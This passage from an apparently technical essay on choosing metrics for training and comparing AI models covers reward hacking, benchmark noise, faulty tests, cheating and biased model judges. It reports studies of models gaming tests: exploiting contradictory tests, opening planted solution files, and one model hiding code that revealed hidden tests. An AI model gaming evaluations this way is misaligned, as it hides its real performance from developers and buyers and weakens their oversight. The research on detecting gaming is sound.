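They also argue that a judge who considers everything can't solve the problem, because a single score carries only one dimension of information. This confuses the number of scores with the number of tasks a score responds to. In Budde's model, one noiseless score with the right sensitivity to each task achieves the first-best surplus. The difficulty with a broad judge is getting those sensitivities right.

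### Do models game more when the task is hard?

The penalized training objective is one reason to expect this. Suppose the reference model games the tests in 0.1% of its attempts at any bug, and the reward for passing is seven times the penalty strength, λ. The exponential tilt then multiplies the weight of every passing attempt by about 1,100, whether or not the fix is real.

| Real fixes before training | Real fixes after | Gaming after | Failures after |
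|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| 0% | 0% | 52% | 48% |

Training rewards real fixes and gaming equally, so it keeps the ratio between them the same. Gaming therefore stays rare on easy bugs, but it accounts for every pass on impossible ones. This calculation treats each bug separately, but in practice, gaming that a model learns on hard bugs could spread to easy ones.

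Zhong and colleagues measured the extreme case, in which a model can pass only by gaming the tests. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told models to follow the instructions. Although every task was impossible to pass honestly, GPT-5's rate of gaming varied widely. It gamed the tests on 76% of the software-project tasks when one expected result was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other, but on only 2.9% of the short programming problems with one wrong result.

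Instructions made a large difference too. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loosely worded prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the software projects, giving it a formal way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%.

These results don't show what happens as a solvable task gets harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. Thaman made hard versions of multi-step data and programming tasks without changing the opportunities for gaming. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models, including the five discussed above, gamed the hard versions at a higher rate.

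| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This is close to the comparison needed to test the theory, since honest work became harder while gaming stayed about as easy. In this section's first example, doubling the difficulty of fixes would lower the suite's share of the first-best surplus from a half to a third. But the hard versions also had tighter time limits, misleading files and extra hidden checks, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The samples were small, and the increases for the models that started near zero could be due to chance.

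Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in three puzzle games and found that most of the five models they tested exploited the shortcuts more as difficulty rose over five levels. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave agents 89 coding tasks and left solutions and tests in a folder the agents weren't supposed to explore. Agents tended to open these files more often on harder tasks. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how long models took, which gaming can itself change. They also counted opening a file as gaming even if the agent later told the user, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run.

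However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to game a number puzzle gamed difficult LeetCode programming problems less often than the easier HumanEval problems, apparently because the LeetCode problems were also harder to game successfully. This fits the theory, in which what matters is how hard honest work is compared with gaming.

It is less clear whether models game tasks because they are struggling. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that an internal signal associated with a task going badly builds up before a model games it, although one of the tests included only five runs with gaming. In the coding tasks with planted files, half of the first offenses came in the first quarter of the run, which is early if gaming is a last resort. Those agents may have opened the files while looking around. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which compared eight models on 20 tasks, found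 that more models tended to attempt gaming on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve.

A model's overall tendency to game is also hard to measure. Four recent models gamed 78–100% of the impossible tasks when Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran them on ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of the tasks on EvilGenie, another benchmark for gaming. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often and gamed the impossible tasks least often. A developer therefore can't assume that a low rate on one benchmark will hold for a different metric or a harder set of tasks.

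### Is gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". Their proof supports a narrower claim, that a system will neglect valued work to some extent if its evaluation omits that work. The loss can be tiny. In the model with three equally valuable aspects, suppose the evaluation omits one and weights the other two correctly. The developer then loses about 0.1% of the possible value if a tenth of the system's behavior follows the evaluation, and about 4% if half does. The loss is 17% in the earlier example, where the evaluation rewards tone heavily.

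They also argue that the problem must grow as systems get more tools, because the number of possible interactions rises roughly with the square of the number of tools, and no evaluation budget can keep up. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Full coverage may well be impossible. But they count aspects of quality without considering how much each one matters, and a developer could cover the most valuable ones first.

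Blocking known ways to game the score can greatly reduce gaming. Thaman restricted access to files, checked intermediate steps and made the scoring stricter. Together, these changes cut gaming from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that models completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The result covers only the kinds of gaming that the benchmark could detect, and a model under further training might find others.

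Designers can also limit optimization. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extremely capable system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. But they also prove that for any limit on that information, some proxy can improve on the starting point if a penalty keeps the system close enough to its original behavior.

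The pessimistic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but real preferences probably allow much more generalization. The optimistic theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them. A developer who can't observe the true objective may not know when to stop, and stopping early also gives up whatever a better metric could have achieved with more training.

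Greater capability doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed impossible software tasks more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 13.9% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 only 0.6%, although both came from the same base model. From that base, R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, and V3 mainly on example answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the training method caused the gap.

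The evidence suggests that some neglect of unmeasured work is unavoidable, but that a developer can reduce gaming by making it harder, making the score less sensitive to it, or limiting how far training goes. The choice between a test suite and a judge depends partly on which kinds of gaming the developer can prevent and on how hard the training tasks are to do honestly. A test suite that causes no problems on easy bugs may become a poor reward when the assistant can rarely fix the bugs that remain.

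## Which metric should be used to compare finished models?

The best metric for comparing finished models is the one most likely to rank them as the true objective would. This likelihood depends on how closely the score would follow the objective without noise, and on how much noise there is. The effort needed to improve on a task no longer matters, unless developers start to optimize for the metric.

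### How comparing differs from training

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant decides to buy a finished assistant instead of training one. The choice of metric can't change how good any candidate's fixes and notes are, so the developer doesn't need the cost matrix. If the scores have no noise, the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter either, although it does in training.

The choice of metric should depend on how much the candidates differ on each task, rather than on how difficult the tasks are. In the training example with equal weights, a notes checker was a poor reward because one model's notes barely varied. But assistants from different companies could differ widely in their notes. Suppose the standard deviation across candidates is twice as large for notes as for fixes, and the two are unrelated. If the developer values both equally, a noiseless notes checker puts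 85% of pairs in the right order.

Difficulty matters again if companies train on problems like those in the benchmark, or release whichever version scores highest on it, because the benchmark then works like a reward.

### The chance of ranking a pair correctly

Let c be the correlation, across candidates, between the true objective and the score each candidate would get without noise. Let R be the metric's *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates and not from noise. If scores and objective are jointly normal, the chance that the metric ranks a random pair correctly is

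½ + arcsin(c√R)/π.

The noisy score has a correlation of c√R with the objective. For any pair of candidates, the gap in score and the gap in objective also have correlation c√R. Two normal quantities with that correlation behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two axes at an angle θ, where cos θ = c√R. The projections have the same sign unless the arrow points into one of two wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the circle's 2π, so the chance of agreement is 1 − θ/π, which equals the expression above.

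Squaring c√R gives c²R, a congruence fraction multiplied by a noise fraction. Budde's surplus formula has the same structure, but its fractions depend on the costs of effort rather than on the differences between candidates.

Suppose the developer values fixes and notes equally, the two are unrelated across candidates, and their standard deviations are in the ratio 3 to 4. The hidden test suite measures only fixes, so it has c = 0.6. Suppose its reliability is 0.98. The judge's grade covers both tasks but also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose it has c = 0.9 and a reliability of only 0.6. Averaging n independent runs raises reliability from R to nR/(1 + (n − 1)R).

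| Metric | One run | Four runs | Sixteen runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite (c = 0.6, R = 0.98) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's grade (c = 0.9, R = 0.6) | 75% | 81% | 84% | 86% |

The noisy, broad metric is better than the test suite even with one run, and its advantage grows with more runs. More runs barely improve the test suite because its problem is that it is too narrow. If the reliability of a single grade were below about 0.44, the test suite would be better for a single run.

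Running the same tasks again averages out luck in the attempts and in the grading, as long as the runs are independent. Only adding new tasks can reduce the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains.

The value of c also depends on the candidates. Suppose fixes and notes vary equally. If they are uncorrelated, a noiseless test suite ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If their correlation is 0.8, because some assistants are better at everything, the suite ranks 90% correctly. A narrow benchmark can therefore work well for years and then fail when a company releases an assistant that is good only at what the benchmark covers. Estimating c requires some measurement of the true objective, for instance from past experiments.

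The formula describes random pairs, but developers usually have to choose between close competitors. On the *sudo L7* benchmark, for example, the margin of error is larger than the gap between the top two models. If the true gap were 1.6 points, each score had a 7.3-point margin of error, and the errors were independent, the better model would score higher in a new run only about 62% of the time.

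METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently tried to broaden its own measure. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. More runs on automatically checkable coding tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

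Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that mechanically scored benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice because they select for clear-cut tasks. Even if that is right, these benchmarks may still rank models correctly, since overstating every model's ability equally doesn't change their order.

### Signal and noise in existing benchmarks

Developers who can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset often train small models instead, and assume that the best dataset for a small model is also best for a large one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how well benchmarks support this decision, using models trained on 25 datasets. For each benchmark, it measured *decision accuracy*, the share of dataset pairs whose order was the same for small models (60 to 750 million parameters) as for models with 1 billion parameters.

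They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise was the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (versions saved late in training), also divided by the average. Neither predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it. This makes sense because how well a benchmark can rank models depends on how large the differences between their scores are relative to the noise.

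They tested three remedies.

- **Dropping noisy subtasks.** MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Using only its 16 subtasks with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. Some of the noisy subtasks were simply faulty. Of the 20 subtasks in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.
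- **Averaging checkpoints.** Scoring each model by the average of its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- **Using a continuous score.** Instead of counting correct answers, they measured how probable the model found the text of the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68.3% to 95.3%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

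The last remedy works especially well for tasks that small models can hardly do. Two models that both fail a problem get the same mark, even if one was much closer to the answer.

These results concern R much more than c. Each benchmark was tested against its own results at a larger scale, so it could have perfect decision accuracy and still measure the wrong thing. Dropping noisy subtasks can also lower c if the developer values what those subtasks cover. If the judge's marks for notes are noisier than those for fixes, this method would remove the notes. The models in the study were also small and unfinished, so the figures may not hold for finished assistants.

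### Tasks that every model passes or fails

A task helps rank two models only if they have different chances of passing it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and every candidate always passes the same 60 and always fails the same 30. Only the remaining ten can affect the order, and a lead of three points means passing three more of those ten. The other 90 cost money to run and make real differences look small, though they add no noise.

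*Item response theory*, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for educational and aptitude tests, describes how much each task contributes. In a common version, a candidate with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Difficulty here means how able a candidate has to be to pass half the time, not how much effort it takes to improve.

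The information an item gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. For a given a, the information is greatest when P is 50%. At 99% it is about 25 times smaller, so it takes about 25 such items to learn as much as from one item at 50%. A benchmark therefore needs hard items to compare strong models and easier items to compare weak ones.

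If all candidates attempt the same items, this model's estimate of ability depends only on the total discrimination of the items each candidate passed. Passing a hard item therefore earns no more credit than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when choosing which items to include and when comparing candidates that attempted different ones, since passing 60% of a hard set may show more ability than passing 80% of an easy set.

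The model also assumes that a single ability explains performance on every item. A coding assistant may have one ability for fixes and another for notes. If most items test fixes, the items on notes will seem to discriminate poorly, so the method will give them little weight even if the developer values notes highly.

METR uses a related scale that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since few people attempted some tasks and nobody succeeded at others. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every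 variation of the analysis. Errors in estimated difficulty therefore seem to shift most models' horizons by similar proportions, which has little effect on a ranking.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing?

Long tasks usually have several parts, and a benchmark can give credit for each part or only for finishing everything. For N tasks with scores sᵢ between 0 and 1, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two measures as

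partial score = 100 × (the sum of the sᵢ)/N

binary score = 100 × (the number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)/N.

The binary score is never higher than the partial score and can be much lower. An agent that gets 90% of the way through every task has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0.

To see how each affects ranking, suppose every task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently. Agent A passes 97% of checkpoints and agent B passes 95%. The partial scores differ by only 2 points on average, while the binary scores differ by 19, at 44% and 25%. The larger gap might suggest that the binary score is better at telling them apart. But it is also much noisier. With 20 tasks, the partial score puts A ahead about 95% of the time and the binary score about 90%. If the agents passed 60% and 50% of checkpoints instead, both would almost certainly have a binary score of zero, so only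 the partial score could rank them. (In practice, one early mistake can cause an agent to miss many checkpoints, which makes the partial score noisier than this.)

The binary score can still be the better choice if unfinished work has no value. A half-completed expense claim is useless to the person who submits it, but fixing half of the bugs on a list may be worthwhile. The choice of score therefore affects congruence as well as noise.

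*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks averaging about 27 checkpoints each, reports both scores and uses the binary score as its main measure. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
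| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Opus 4.7 is ahead of GPT-5.5 on the binary score when it can take several actions per step, but slightly behind on the partial score. The researchers conclude that the Claude Opus models' real advantage is turning partial progress into finished tasks. That may be true, but chance could also explain the difference between these two models. The gap in binary scores is 5.2 points, and its standard error would be about 5 points, assuming one attempt at each of 108 tasks and independent errors.

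Every model in the researchers' comparison of task lengths had a binary score of zero on tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. Those tasks therefore don't affect a binary ranking of these models, although they may be the ones a buyer cares about most.

Other benchmarks combine the two approaches. In *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), agents handle purchasing and manufacturing in business software. An agent that breaks an explicit rule gets only partial credit for the rules it followed, and no credit for finding a cheap plan or keeping good records. This prevents an agent from making up for a missed deadline by saving money.

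### Comparing scores from different sources

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Tabbit, a website that summarized the launch, describes this as a partial score on the offline tasks from the benchmark's August release. *RSIAgent* lists 82 tasks in that subset, compared with 108 in the full set. Comparing Astra's score with Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6% would misleadingly make Astra look more than three times as good. Opus 4.8's score of 54.8% is more relevant, but it comes from a different set of tasks. OpenAI's figure of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison because OpenAI reports it alongside Astra's.

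Smaller decisions also affect scores. *RSIAgent* counts a task that failed during setup as a zero, which can lower an agent's score by up to 1.2 points. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent run shell commands as well as click and type, while most official results use only clicking and typing.

The software that connects a model to a benchmark, called a *harness*, can matter even more. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments when its harness let it keep notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between requests. A developer can use either harness but needs to use the same one for every candidate, unless the goal is to compare each model and its harness as a package.

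### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, and for some time it was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name, and some checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

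That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so this ceiling may partly explain the slow progress.

The faulty problems can change the order of models as well as lower their scores, because a model can pass them by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning the software release in which the developers had added the required parameter. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce some of the problems or solutions. A ranking of models that score near the ceiling may therefore reflect which model was trained on more of the benchmark.

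OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers found faults in 34.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which may explain some of those passes.

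Stronger tests can change how models rank. Rana and Ivanov cite research in which such tests changed leaderboard rankings in 40.9% of cases on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 24.4% of cases on SWE-bench Verified.

Benchmarks outside coding have this problem too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concludes that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker rejected a valid solution or because the task was impossible. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. The samples were small, and the researchers didn't check whether any attempts marked as successes had actually failed.

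Errors like these change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others. If every model's failures included the same share of wrong verdicts, correcting those verdicts would narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. However, a model that finds unusual but valid solutions would lose more points than its rivals.

### How cheating affects a ranking

How cheating is scored can matter more than any other scoring decision. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. For instance, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

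| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the general trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

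Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success mostly measures how well the model can exploit the tests. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why its confidence interval was so wide.

A buyer who wants working software should usually count cheating as failure, because copying the answer to a test doesn't help fix a real bug. Someone assessing whether a model could be dangerous may care more about what it could do if it tried to solve the task properly. Neither has good reason to count cheating as an ordinary success.

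The choice of metric matters more because models cheat at different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 had 39% and Grok had 78%. A benchmark that doesn't detect cheating would favor the models that cheat most. These rates, like other measures of gaming, may not hold on other benchmarks.

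### Biased judges

A model judge can grade work that no test can check, but its errors may favor some candidates. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that model judges favor long, fluent and confident answers, favor their own output, and are influenced by the order in which they see answers. An agent that fluently and confidently reports making a booking may therefore pass even if the booking never went through.

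Suppose assistant A succeeds on 60% of tasks and assistant B on 55%. A judge recognizes every success, but also passes 5% of A's failures and 20% of B's because B writes more convincingly. The measured success rates are 62% for A and 64% for B, which reverses their order. If the judge instead passed 17% of each assistant's failures, A would still be ahead, by about 4 points instead of 5. For ranking, an error rate that is the same for every candidate is much less harmful than one that differs.

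As in training, repetition doesn't remove this kind of bias. A consistent preference for fluent answers lowers c in the ranking formula but leaves R high, so more runs would only make the developer more confident that B is better.

Quinn and colleagues tried to make a judge harder to fool by having a program revise the judge's rubric to agree better with the known outcomes of a set of agent runs. On a set of customer-service tasks, the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the revised one. But the whole difference came from three runs, so this is weak evidence. On shopping tasks with graded outcomes, the revised rubric's scores were slightly further from the correct ones but ranked the outcomes slightly better, which matters more for comparing models.

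A judge from the same family as one of the candidates is a particular concern. OSWorld 2.0 uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and also ranks Sonnet. Any bias would have a limited effect because the judge decides only 11.53% of the total score and answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, the same Qwen model acts as agent and judge.

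Using judges from different companies can reveal some of these biases. In their audit, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model classify the same 150 failures. The two disagreed in 74 cases, either on whether the verdict was right or on what had gone wrong. People then reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the cases on which the models agreed. Reviewing cases of agreement can catch biases that both judges share.

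## When is it better to combine several metrics?

Combining metrics is better when their errors are mostly independent, or when one metric can correct a fault in another. In the model, an extra metric never lowers the surplus if the developer chooses the best weights, because they can give a useless metric a weight of zero. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and bad estimates can make the combination worse than one of its metrics alone.

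A weighted sum also lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. If that is unacceptable, the developer can set a minimum for each metric instead.

### Finding the best weights

Suppose the developer rewards a weighted sum of several scores. Let s be the list of weights, and let Y be a matrix in which each row contains one metric's sensitivities. The noise matrix N has each metric's noise variance on the diagonal and the covariances between different metrics' errors in the other entries.

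The agent responds to the combined sensitivities, Y′s, so its effort is ½K⁻¹Y′s. The surplus is then

½d′K⁻¹Y′s − ¼s′YK⁻¹Y′s − ½rs′Ns,

where the three terms are the benefit, the cost of effort and the cost of noise. It is highest when

s = (YK⁻¹Y′ + 2rN)⁻¹YK⁻¹d.

Thiele derives the same formula in slightly different notation. The last part, YK⁻¹d, measures how much valuable work each metric encourages. The inverse reduces the weight of metrics that are noisy or that duplicate each other.

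We can apply this to the two metrics from Budde's example, where the developer values only fixes but writing notes makes fixing easier. The test suite has sensitivities (1, 0) and a variance of 1, and the judge's grade has sensitivities (1, 1) and a variance of 2. We assume their errors are independent. When r is 2, the formula gives weights of 0.2 on the test suite and 0.133 on the grade. Using both metrics gives a surplus of 0.133, compared with 0.083 for either alone.

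| Risk aversion, r | Weights on test suite, grade | Share of first-best surplus, test suite alone | Grade alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.29, 0.18 | 40% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.13 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.07 | 11.8% | 12.5% | 21.6% |

When r is 5, switching from the test suite to the grade raises the share of the first-best surplus by less than one percentage point, while using both raises it by almost ten. If a developer can use both metrics, which one is better may therefore matter much less than it seemed.

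The combination works well because independent errors partly cancel. At r = 2, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the combined score has sensitivities (5, 2) and a variance of 17. Its generalized congruence is 0.92, between the test suite's 1 and the grade's 0.75. But its cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio is 3.1, compared with 1.33 for the test suite and 2 for the grade.

Developers can also avoid choosing weights by using different metrics for different problems, as in the earlier experiment that mixed exact checks with rubrics. That experiment doesn't show how to weight two scores for the same answer.

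### Using one metric to correct another

A metric can be useful even if it measures nothing the developer wants. Suppose a judge favors long answers, and a program counts their length exactly. The developer can subtract the length from the grade, weighted to cancel this bias.

In the earlier training example, where a preference for length cut the judge's figure from 0.24 to 0.125, subtracting the length count would bring it back up to about 0.23. (The small remaining loss comes from having to estimate the effect of one more variable.)

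This example assumes that length is unrelated to quality. If longer notes tend to be better, subtracting the full effect of length would also remove some of the reward for good notes. The developer also has to know about the bias to measure it.

### Enough metrics to get the ideal division of effort

Unlike a single metric, several metrics let the developer control how the agent divides its effort among the tasks as well as how hard it works. Thiele shows that if there are at least as many suitable metrics as tasks, the developer can choose weights that make the combined score fully congruent, so the agent divides its effort exactly as the developer would.

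Each metric has to provide information that the others don't. With three or more tasks, a third metric can respond to the tasks in different proportions from either of the first two and still give the developer no further control over how the agent divides its effort. This happens when its sensitivities to the tasks are a weighted sum of the first two metrics' sensitivities.

However, Thiele (2009) concludes in *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* that it is optimal to aim for the ideal division only if the combination of metrics that produces it also makes the evaluation as precise as possible. In the model, this requires the noise matrix N to be proportional to YK⁻¹Y′.

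With Budde's two metrics, the test suite alone produces the ideal division of two units of fixes to one of notes, but the best combination of the test suite and the grade at r = 2 produces four to three. The developer accepts too many notes because adding the grade reduces the loss from noise by more than the loss from the extra notes.

Thiele's condition is easier to understand when each task has its own metric with a sensitivity of 1, and the tasks and errors are independent. With the best weights, the effort on a task is then

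1/(1 + 2rkσ²)

of the ideal amount, where k is the task's difficulty and σ² is the noise in its metric. The division is ideal if this share is the same for every task, which requires harder tasks to have more precise metrics.

For example, suppose fixes have a difficulty of 4.5, notes have a difficulty of 0.5, and r is 1. If both metrics have a variance of 1, the assistant puts 10% of the ideal effort into fixes and 50% of the ideal effort into notes. If the variance of the metric for fixes is 1/9 instead, the assistant puts 50% of the ideal effort into each. Coding may be closer to this second case than many jobs are, because tests can measure fixes very precisely, while judges' scores for notes are noisy.

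Thiele's condition is too strict for some objectives, because the proof establishes what is needed for the ideal division of effort to be best under every possible objective. If the developer in this example values only fixes, all the weight should go on the metric for fixes, and the division of effort is ideal no matter how noisy the metric for notes is.

In training, the case for a fully congruent combination gets stronger with more data. If we use the Gaussian illustration, where G is the covariance of performance on k tasks and n is the number of scored attempts, the best weights become

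s = (YGY′ + (k/n)N)⁻¹YGd.

The noise term shrinks as n grows, so with enough metrics and attempts, the best combination approaches the fully congruent one. This extension of the earlier illustration is not a published result.

### A more sensitive metric can deserve less weight

Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) found in *Balancing Performance Measures* that when an agent has several tasks, a metric that becomes more sensitive to the agent's work doesn't always get more weight, even if it is perfectly congruent. The best weights trade off the congruence of the overall score against the risk it imposes on the agent, so each metric's weight depends on the others.

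Suppose the developer values fixes and notes equally, the two are equally hard and independent, and we use the equal-cost model with r = 1. One metric is a judge's grade with sensitivities (1, 1), and the other is a notes checker with sensitivities (0, 1). Their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. The best weights are 0.6 on the grade and 0.2 on the checker.

If the grade becomes twice as sensitive to fixes, its best weight falls to 0.45 and the checker's rises to 0.27. The surplus still rises, from 0.70 to 0.82, because the grade is more informative about fixes. But the grade now also pulls effort toward fixes, which the extra weight on the checker partly corrects. Choosing weights by sensitivity alone would therefore be a mistake.

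### Minimum scores instead of weights

A weighted sum suits an objective in which good performance on one task can make up for poor performance on another. If good notes are worthless without a working fix, the developer could instead require a certain pass rate on the test suite and choose the assistant with the highest grade among those that reach it.

In the simple model, any such requirement has an equivalent weight. For instance, requiring half a unit of fixes has the same effect as rewarding fixes just enough to get half a unit. The requirement and the weight have different effects when the difficulty changes.

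Suppose a unit of fixes is worth 0.8 and fixes have a difficulty of 0.5. A weight of 0.5 produces half a unit of fixes, which is worth 0.4 and takes 0.125 in effort. If fixes become nine times as hard, the same weight produces only 0.06 units. A minimum of half a unit would still produce that amount, but the effort would rise to 1.125, nearly three times what the fixes are worth.

A minimum therefore protects performance on a hard task however much effort that takes, which is the opposite of Schnedler's advice to shift weight toward easy tasks. Setting a minimum makes sense if any lower score is unacceptable, but it wastes effort if the number is only a rough target.

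Noise can also make an assistant fail a minimum requirement that it actually meets. Suppose an assistant meets ten requirements, and each test has a 5% chance of failing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the assistant passes all ten tests only about 60% of the time. The developer can reduce these false failures by running each test more times or by allowing a small margin below each minimum.

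Penalizing a model for moving away from the reference model has much the same effect as limiting how far it can move, so the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier are some evidence that constraints can help in training.

### Learning from many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the idea of minimum scores. They argue that it is much easier to express an intention through many specific requirements than through a single score. Each requirement in their framework has its own measure of error, set of situations and maximum acceptable error. The aim is to minimize the chance of failing a requirement drawn at random.

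In the self-driving example, imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and avoiding collisions in hazardous situations would be separate requirements. Once imitation is good enough, further improvement doesn't count, so it can't make up for collisions. The evaluation can also give hazardous situations a lot of weight even though they are rare on real roads.

Their training method, *proxy-boosting*, adjusts the weights automatically.

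1. Give every requirement the same weight and train a model on the weighted average of the errors.
2. Test the model on fresh examples from each requirement.
3. Raise the weight of requirements the model fails badly and lower the weight of those it meets easily.
4. Train another model with the new weights, and repeat.

The result is a collection of models, and the developer picks one at random each time the system runs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with enough rounds, this collection meets every training requirement on average, though any single model in it might still fail some of them.

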